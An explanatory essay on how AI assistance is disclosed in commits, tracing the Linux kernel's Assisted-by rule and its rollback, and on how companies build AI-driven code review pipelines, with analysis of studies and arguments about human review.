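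Developers can add labelled lines, called trailers, at the end of a commit message. The Linux kernel project requires a `Signed-off-by` trailer. By adding it, a person certifies that they wrote the change or received it from someone entitled to pass it on, and that they may submit it under the project's licence. This statement is called the Developer Certificate of Origin. A maintainer who passes the patch along adds another sign-off. Signing off doesn't certify that the code works or that the signer understands it.

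The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who submits AI-written code must review all of it, check the licensing, sign off and take full responsibility, which is more than the certificate itself requires. Sasha Levin drafted the rule after a 2025 maintainers' meeting, and it shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Levin did not commit to enforcing it.

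The rule also introduced the `Assisted-by` line, which at first had to name the AI tool and the exact model. Contributors could list specialised analysis tools after it, but not ordinary tools such as editors and compilers. In a message to the kernel mailing list, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the commits made with a model if a court ruled against it over copyright, or if it turned out to tend to produce a certain kind of security flaw. He couldn't say whether the information would ever prove useful for either purpose.

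A hypothetical commit, with email addresses left out, might look like this:

```text
Author:     Ana Silva
Committer:  Tom Berg

    example: wait 30 seconds before retrying a transfer

    msleep() takes milliseconds, so the driver retried
    after 30 ms and overloaded the device.

    Fixes: 4c1d0e9a7b21 ("example: retry failed transfers")
    Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4.6 sparse
    Signed-off-by: Ana Silva
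    Signed-off-by: Tom Berg
```

The `Assisted-by` line is modelled on a real one from *scripts/checkpatch: add Assisted-by: tag validation*, the patch that made the kernel's format checker recognise the label. A reviewer can see that an AI helped, that Ana used a checker called sparse, and that she is responsible for the result. Someone investigating a fault a year later can also see that Tom accepted the change and which earlier commit it was meant to fix, and can search for other commits that name the same model. But neither can tell whether Claude found the original fault, wrote the fix or only drafted the commit message.

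### Why the maintainers gave up on it

In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening the label to `Assisted-by: LLM` (large language model). He complained in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) that the kernel's history had become free advertising for AI companies. He would have preferred to drop disclosure, since most people outside the core group ignored it, but thought the short form would at least prompt reviewers to look carefully. Corbet replied that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it.

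Jeff Layton soon posted a patch to drop it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected that poor compliance should be fixed by getting people to comply. In the message, which Koolstra (2026) quotes, he said contributors could make up a name for the model, because he only wanted a signal that they had used one.

Vlastimil Babka thought enforcement was impossible, because a contributor can deny using AI and nobody can prove otherwise. If reviewers then give labelled patches lower priority, they penalize honest contributors. Pinchart (2026) answered that hiding AI use has consequences too, since kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will demand more from anyone who deceives them. That would deter people who expect to be caught, but Babka's complaint was that people who hide their AI use usually aren't caught.

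Several participants cared more about how AI had helped than whether it had. Konstantin Ryabitsev, replying to Corbet's revised version of the patch (2026), showed that an agent could easily learn to write `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Another developer suggested adding comments after the label, ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner replied (2026) that each part of the kernel should set its own rule. The kernel adopted the plain `LLM` version, which was in the documentation by September. Meanwhile, at least one maintainer was deleting the labels from patches before applying them.

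In October Levin, who had drafted the rule, proposed removing the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now supported him. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Pinchart still wanted clear expectations about AI use, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that the kernel wouldn't forbid particular tools, and that developers should understand what they are doing whichever they use. His reply is an argument against banning AI, which a label doesn't do. The removal was still waiting to be merged on October 16.

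Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to the Linux news site LWN, as quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Ryabitsev had suggested this in a July 2025 discussion of an earlier proposal, *Tool disclosure tag* (2025). A cover letter gives the contributor room to explain, and the reviewer gets the explanation when she needs it. But Git doesn't store the letter with the code, so anyone investigating the code later has to find it in the mailing list's archive. One participant in the July discussion had defended the label because people can search for a standard line much more easily than for a vague paragraph.

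### What a missing label means

Even with the label, people mostly couldn't tell whether AI had introduced a terrible defect, although LPAR, a personal blog, objects that nobody will readily be able to tell once the label is gone. About 10% of the 18,533 commits made for Linux 7.3 carried the label, up from about 5% in the first test version of 7.2. Developers believe the real share of AI-assisted commits is much higher, though nobody has measured it. Some contributors left the label out deliberately, and others had never heard of it. The kernel's main guide to submitting patches didn't mention the labeling rule when Corbet proposed adding a pointer to it.

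If every label is truthful, the share of unlabelled commits that involved AI is

*(u − l) ÷ (1 − l)*

where *u* is the share of all commits that involved AI and *l* is the share with a label. If the true share were 40%, then a third of the unlabelled commits would involve AI, since (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 is about 0.33. A maintainer who took a missing label to mean human work would be wrong one time in three.

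Missing labels also distort comparisons between AI-assisted and human commits. Suppose also that 4% of AI-assisted commits contain a fault, compared with 2% of human ones. The fault rate would then be 4% for labelled commits and 2.7% for unlabelled ones, so AI-assisted commits would appear about one and a half times as likely to contain a fault, when they were actually twice as likely.

Research on coding agents has the same problem. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) identified agents' pull requests by traces such as branch names that begin with "codex/" or the line `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. They counted the rest as human unless a bot account had opened them. Among 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind, the agents' work was about as likely as the human work to introduce bugs, or less likely. However, any unlabelled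 AI work in the human group would have made the two groups look more alike.

### Co-author lines and Agent Trace

Claude Code adds its co-author line by default, so disclosure doesn't depend on the developer remembering it. GitHub uses the line to list Claude beside the human author. Developers can switch it off or delete it, which may partly explain why Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found 6,057 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 219 from Claude Code. The line is the same whether Claude wrote the whole commit or corrected a comma. It is a poor fit for the kernel, whose maintainers expect a co-developer to sign off as well.

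Agent Trace, a draft specification that the company behind the Cursor editor proposed in January 2026, records AI's contribution line by line. The coding tool creates the record as it works. In simplified form, the record for the three-line function that retries a failed upload might be:

```json
{
  "revision": "a1b2c3d",
  "path": "src/upload.ts",
  "lines": [12, 14],
  "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model": "claude-opus-4.6" },
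  "conversation": "chat-4821"
}
```

The contributor can also be "human", "mixed" or "unknown". The conversation is probably the most useful field, because it may contain the only written specification. A reviewer could see from it that the product manager had asked for 30 seconds, and that neither she nor the engineer had said how many times the app should try. An investigator could use `git blame` to find the commit behind a faulty line, then look up that commit's record.

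| Record | What it covers | Who adds it | Names the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Assisted-by: LLM` | Whole commit | Submitter | No |
| `Assisted-by: LLM [design, tests]` | Whole commit, by type of work | Agent, if instructed | No |
| `Co-Authored-By: Claude` | Whole commit | Tool, by default | Sometimes |
| Agent Trace | Ranges of lines | Tool | Yes |

More detail makes the record more fragile. Line numbers are valid only for one version of a file. Many teams combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, and the combined commit gets a new identifier. Unless a tool updates the trace, it then points to a commit that is no longer in the main history. Conversations can contain passwords, and the company that stores the conversations may delete them. Reading a long conversation could easily take more time than reading three lines of code.

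Mixed authorship is hard to record at any level of detail. If an agent writes a function and an engineer changes its waiting time to 30 seconds, the label "mixed" is accurate but doesn't show who chose that number. The kernel developers also couldn't agree on how much AI help should require a label. One of them contrasted a patch that an AI produced in a single attempt with one that a developer carefully reviewed afterward. Under the plain rule, both get the same `Assisted-by: LLM` label.

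### Do the descriptions match the code?

Nobody appears to have given reviewers the same change with and without one of these records and measured what they understood. Two studies come closer by comparing agents' descriptions with their code. Both used a public collection of GitHub pull requests from five agents, gathered in 2025.

In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) examined about 24,000 merged pull requests by agents and 5,000 by people. They used language models to convert each description and its code changes into two lists of numbers, then scored how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical directions. With one model, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. With another, agents averaged 0.83 and people 0.78.

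By this measure, agents' descriptions are therefore at least as close to their code as people's are. But a description can match the code's topic and still be wrong. "Wait 30 seconds, then retry the upload" would probably get a high score as a description of the faulty upload function, because the code contains a wait, a number of seconds and an upload, but the app actually waits 30 milliseconds. Ogenrwot and Businge say that their scores don't measure reviewers' understanding.

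*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents wrote better commit messages than people, scoring 0.72 against 0.68. The test may favour agents because it compared each message with one that another AI model had written from the same code. People did slightly better on whole pull requests, at 0.88 against 0.86. That test compared the pull request's description with its commit messages, so a mistake repeated in both would have raised the score.

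Pham and Ghaleb also followed the functions and classes that agents and people added. Most remained, but later commits removed 7.3% of the agents' and 4.1% of the people's. Of those removed, half of the agents' were gone within three days and half of the people's within 34 days.

Some of the difference in timing may come from the data. Codex accounted for about two-thirds of the agents' pull requests but launched in May 2025, and the data include pull requests only through that July. If the researchers could see removals only within that period, most agent code had a few weeks to be removed, while human code had months. That would shorten the median time to removal for agent code, but it can't explain why more of it was removed. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change often. Quick removal might also mean that reviewers approved code the team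 didn't need, or that someone tidied up promptly, and a label can't show which.

The kernel's document also has rules for agents that find bugs, and these probably help reviewers more than the label does. The agent must try to reproduce the bug unless it is trivial, write a fix, test the fix and state plainly what it couldn't build or test. The document says maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. If a report includes a program that reproduces the bug, a reviewer can run it regardless of who wrote it.

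### Who gets a careful reading

The evidence that labels bias reviewers is mostly anecdotal. One kernel reviewer wrote in July that he tries to review first-time contributors' small fixes but doesn't bother if a patch "reeks of AI", because he does this work to draw people into the community. He was judging patches by their style, so leaving out the label wouldn't have helped the contributor. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, projects merged 77% of the agents' closed pull requests and 83% of the people's, but the two groups did different kinds of work. To measure bias, researchers would have to attach labels at random to identical patches.

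The label is a poor way for reviewers to choose which patches to skip. People who disclose AI use have at least learned and followed the rules, so their patches may well be better than unlabeled AI-written ones. Reviewers do have a reason to look for shortcuts, though. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that a reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code stepped down because "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much".

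*LLM disclosure* (Corbet, 2025) quotes a different test, which the kernel developer NeilBrown proposed in November 2025, before the rule existed. He argued that contributors don't need to credit the tool if they understand a change and can defend it as fully as if they had written it. Whether a contributor understands the change is much closer to what a maintainer needs to know, but no trailer can establish it. Ana's sign-off looks the same whether she studied the fix for an hour or never opened it, and the fix may be wrong in either case. Tom can test the fix and ask her why the driver waits 30 seconds and what happens if the second attempt fails too. But they work by email, so she can paste his questions into Claude and send back its answers.

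## Review tools and CI pipelines built around agents

A kernel maintainer who doubts a patch can question its author, but a team whose agents open dozens of pull requests a day can't do that for each one. Some companies have therefore rebuilt review so that agents and automated checks examine every change and people read only the ones that seem to need it. This saves a lot of reading, but it is hard to tell whether it lets more faults through, because few companies count the faults that reach their users, and the most careful tests of AI reviewers use very short programs.

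### Grace and its ten stages

A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for older relatives, had agents build its Grace platform from the first commit. In ten months the team opened 3,478 pull requests across four repositories, about 16 per working day, and merged 2,822, or 81%. The figures come from an article by AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, that promoted a conference where one of the company's engineers was due to speak.

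Grace's agents work in isolated Git worktrees (separate copies of the files), so they can't disturb one another's unsaved work the way Bun's agents did. They also follow structured plans and keep background information from one session to the next. A pipeline of several agents then reviews the changes in ten stages. AAIF doesn't name the stages or say which ones require a person's approval.

People still have to repair the system when it fails, and they may not know the code well enough to do it. Austin Brown, an engineer, calls this problem "comprehension debt". Work that used to take an engineer two days now takes two hours, but if a retry function brings down the server in the middle of the night, the engineer may be reading that function for the first time during the outage.

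The 81% merge rate doesn't measure quality. A pipeline that approved everything would have a higher rate. The 656 pull requests the team didn't merge may have contained faults, but they may also have been duplicates or unfinished work. AAIF gives no figures for defects, review hours or cost. To judge the ten stages, outsiders would need to know how many faults each one caught, how many got past all of them, and how much time people spent.

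### A pipeline with published stages

The team behind Anthropic's Claude Code has been more open about its own pipeline. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, explains that most review now happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter, and a second agent reads the change in a fresh session. That agent hasn't already assumed that `setTimeout` counts in seconds, so it has a better chance of noticing the error in the upload function. The pull request then goes through these stages:

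| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Required CI | Tools check types and style, run tests on several platforms and build the product |
| AI code review | Agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding |
| Security review | A separate pass looks for security flaws |
| Approval | A classifier decides whether no person, one or two must approve |
| Merge queue | The checks run again on the newest code with the change added |
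| Internal release | Anthropic's staff use the change before customers do |
| Gradual release | Users on the "latest" version get it before those on the stable one |

A failed check or an open finding from either AI review blocks the merge, and changes to some files always need a person. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one human, who can be the author. GitHub's rule for Copilot is stricter, because the person who requested a change can't supply a required approval.

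Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), which is a good result for twice the output. But the team can also deal with a fault by switching the feature off or merging a further fix, and neither counts as a revert. If engineers used those methods more often, the revert rate would fall even if the code were no better. Wang says the team also watches its incident rate, because saving time on review doesn't help if people then spend that time on repairs.

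### The load on CI

The automated stages run on every pull request, so their cost grows with the number of changes:

*CI load = changes × runs per change × work per run*

For the hypothetical team whose agents tripled its pull requests, CI work triples. If the agents also push twice as many versions of each change, CI work rises sixfold. A merge queue adds at least one more run.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 in September, and that source control, builds and CI had become its bottleneck. These figures slightly overstate the growth. The May figure is an average, while the company's chart, reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9.

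CI alone made about 25 million copies of the code a day, or more than 800 for every merged change, based on the peak merge rate. A compressed copy is over 25 gigabytes, so fetching each one in full would have moved more than 600 petabytes a day. These figures don't measure what the traffic cost. Seven people built a replacement for Git, and the company finished moving to it in five months. Few companies will need anything like this.

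AI review also costs money. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the company's commercial reviewer as more expensive than its simpler open-source tool. The reviewer assigns more agents to large or complex changes and gives trivial ones a light pass, so the cost is roughly proportional to the amount there is to check.

### Letting low-risk changes through

Teams that can't review every code change have to decide which ones can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, Meta's system for doing this. For changes written by AI and bots, RADAR applies fixed safety rules, then a score that predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident, then a review by an AI agent. A change that fails at any stage goes to a person. For changes written by people, RADAR can allow a merge with human review afterwards or, under stricter criteria,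 with no human review. It excludes open-source code and code covered by the US law on financial reporting.

A risk threshold largely determines which code changes can skip human review in Meta's system. At the default setting for one part of the system, only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk scores qualify. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when Meta raised a threshold from the lowest-risk 25% of changes to the lowest-risk 50%, the "automation yield" rose to 60.31% without breaching its safety limits. This yield can't be the share of all Meta's changes that skipped human review, since at most half could qualify. It is presumably a share of some group with lower risk than average, such as bots' routine edits.

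A score for the chance of an incident covers only half of the risk:

*expected damage = chance of a fault × harm the fault would do*

A one-line change to a spending limit may be very unlikely to contain a fault, but a fault there could be disastrous. Teams therefore also keep lists of code that a person must always review. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, would send changes to payments, authorisation rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. GitHub's September 2026 setting for AI approvals can enforce such a list.

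Any of these systems would struggle with the upload function. It is three lines long, touches no payments and passes its tests, so a classifier might well rate it low-risk, yet it sends a stream of retries to a server that is already down. Sorting by risk works better when the harm depends on which file changed than when it depends on how the code behaves under load. Datadog, a monitoring software company that handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, built an AI reviewer for faults in how code behaves under load. According to AAIF, it looks only for reliability problems such as missing timeouts, tries to verify each one, and points to the line responsible.

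### Smaller changes and stated intent

When a person has to read a change, its size matters. SmartBear, which sells review software, studied 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. According to Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review*, reviewers found far fewer defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour or read more than 200 to 400 lines without a break.

An agent can divide a large change into a sequence of pull requests that build on one another. For the upload feature, the first might add the types for seconds and milliseconds, the next the retry function, and the last the calls to it. A 9,000-line change would become about 23 pull requests of 400 lines. Reading them all would still take more than 22 hours at 400 lines an hour, but no single review would exceed the limit, and the team could undo one piece without undoing the rest. But each piece can look fine even if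 the pieces don't fit together correctly, so somebody should also review the plan.

Agents could also explain their changes better. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that an agent usually works out why it is making a change and then discards that reasoning, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. He wants every pull request to state its purpose, list the alternatives the agent rejected, and include proof that somebody ran the code. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) describes an attempt to enforce such standards automatically, with a gate that a pull request must pass before it goes to a human reviewer.

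Doximity's *How I Stopped Dreading 9000-Line PRs and Remain the Engineer* (2026) describes how an engineer there goes further by having an agent read the change and report what he would otherwise have inferred from the code. He then makes the decisions himself. This is much faster than reading 9,000 lines, but he can judge only what the agent reports. For the upload function, a summary beginning "waits 30 seconds before retrying" would state the intent correctly but hide the fault.

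In *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), the programming-tool maker JetBrains and researchers at Lund University in Sweden argue that ordinary review tools show what changed, but the hard part is knowing which parts to trust. A reviewer knows which areas a colleague tends to rush, but an AI model writes every line with the same apparent confidence. Their framework would mark individual segments of a change with signals of risk and confidence, so that reviewers could spend more time on the segments that need it.

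The framework came out of design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals. These are reasonable ways to learn what reviewers want, but they don't show that the signals would help reviewers find more faults. Confidence is the weaker of the two signals. An agent that mistakenly treats `setTimeout` delays as seconds instead of milliseconds could assign high confidence to the faulty line and mark it as safe. A risk signal that flagged every line that sends traffic to the server would at least draw reviewers' attention to the right place.

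### How well AI reviewers find faults

In the most careful recent test, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, 300 short Python programs and asked whether each met its written requirement. Codex accepted none of the 157 buggy programs, but it also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%), about twice the average rate for six chat models that couldn't run code.

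Some of those 26 rejections may have been right. Across his whole study, Farrag found 79 programs labeled "correct" that had passed his first check of the labels but failed on valid inputs. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. This tests the correction but doesn't show that the original was wrong.

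False alarms matter because most changes are correct. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, an agent with these rates flags all 10 and about 16 of the 90 correct ones, so most of its alarms are false. Farrag's chat models look better when asked to explain and fix each fault. Measured against corrected labels, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs and accepted 0.8% of buggy ones. When they correctly rejected a program, their fix passed the tests 93% of the time, so a developer would also have a fix to try.

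These programs are single functions, and a pull request may contain dozens. Suppose a correct change consists of ten functions and the agent wrongly rejects each with a probability of 18.2%, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts all ten is

*(1 − 0.182)^10 ≈ 0.13*

so it would reject seven of every eight correct changes of that size. A real agent reviews the whole change at once and won't behave like this, but the calculation shows why a rate for one function can't simply carry over.

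The perfect score on buggy programs is even less likely to carry over to pull requests. The function and its written requirement contained everything a reviewer needed. In a pull request, the requirement may be a vague sentence, and the fault may lie in a file that the change doesn't touch. No one can tell from the retry function alone that the app already has another one. The bugs in these programs also contradict a stated requirement, which a missing limit on retries does not. Farrag limits his conclusions to short, self-contained functions.

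Osmani reports that an engineer ran four commercial reviewers on 146 real pull requests. They flagged 617 different places in the code, 93.4% of which were flagged by only one tool. Osmani concludes that a team should run two reviewers of different kinds. That is sensible if the findings are real, but four tools that raised false alarms at random would overlap just as little. And if the findings are mostly real, the tools probably missed many other problems, just as two proofreaders who mark almost entirely different errors have probably both missed many more.

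After Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Osmani reports that engineers marked under 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. Engineers may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it, so the true error rate could be higher.

### Who reviews AI-written code now

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by the publisher LeadDev. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells independent AI review and benefits if agents reviewing their own code sounds alarming.

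In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, which makes that figure less alarming. At least 29% must therefore have given both answers, and they use agent review in addition to human review. However, when asked how well they understand AI-written changes, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

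Risk-based review also looks harder in practice than in theory, since 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. And many organisations couldn't tell whether a new process had worked. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, while 30% said it tracks how many AI tokens it uses.

Sources differ on whether unreviewed merges are becoming more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests in public projects with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human pull requests. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 22% for human pull requests. Agents' code therefore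 gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Osmani cites data from the analytics company Faros AI in which unreviewed merges rose by 31% as teams used more AI.

### Monperrus's case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that most code changes no longer need mandatory human review. He gives three reasons: agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply, people who review agents' code provide little real assurance, and human review of routine changes now costs more than it is worth.

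The evidence for the first premise is mostly indirect. Monperrus cites agents' high scores at fixing real bugs, but those agents started from a bug report, while a reviewer has to find out whether anything is wrong. He also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but Farrag's models changed their verdict on 2.6% of repeated requests, and 28 of 167 wrongful rejections became acceptances on a second try. Reviewers also learn the codebase by reading changes. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations on demand, but somebody still has to read those, and Grace's engineers ended up with comprehension debt despite ten stages of AI review.

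The second premise is partly right. Review time grew at the Jellyfish firms, which supports his claim that human review doesn't scale. But reviewers there also left more comments and sent more changes back, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that review of AI-written code becomes a rubber stamp.

Establishing the third premise would require comparing the faults that people and agents catch in the same changes. Monperrus lists that comparison as future research and admits that without it, claims about which is better rest on proxy evidence. He also keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and requirements that no agent has seen, so his proposal is much closer to what the Claude Code team already does than his title suggests. The proposal also depends on something recognising which changes need human approval. The upload function lacked a retry limit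 that nobody had told the agent about, but it would look like a routine change.

### Depierre's case that people can't keep up

In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument* (2026), written about a year before it was published, software consultant Thomas Depierre argues against the common assurance that AI-written code is fine as long as somebody reviews it. He cites research that people can review code effectively for only about an hour at a time, at about 400 lines an hour. He guesses that most people can manage two such sessions a day, so one developer can properly review about 800 lines a day. He also cites tentative evidence that people who review AI-written code find fewer defects but feel more certain that they found them all.

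The Cisco study supports the limit on lines, though it measured people reviewing other people's code. He says the number of sessions is his own estimate. At Anthropic's peak of 30,000 merges a day, even if changes averaged 50 lines, reading them all would take 3,750 hours, or 1,875 people doing two sessions each. No company can operate that way, so he is right about volume.

AI could still speed up programming under this limit, contrary to his conclusion. Few developers finish anything like 800 lines a day by hand, so one who was limited to that much reviewed code could still produce far more than before. The limit is also on reading code, and a type checker, a proof or a comparison on live traffic can rule out some problems that a reviewer would otherwise have to look for by reading. A team with good checks can spend its two sessions on the rest.

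Overconfidence is the more troubling part of his argument, because a reviewer who is sure she has found every fault won't ask for a better tool. The LeadDev respondents don't sound overconfident, but they were describing their understanding in general, and someone who doubts herself in a survey can still approve a particular change without hesitation. A company could test for overconfidence with little effort by planting a few known faults in agents' pull requests, asking reviewers how sure they are before they approve, and removing any missed faults before the merge.
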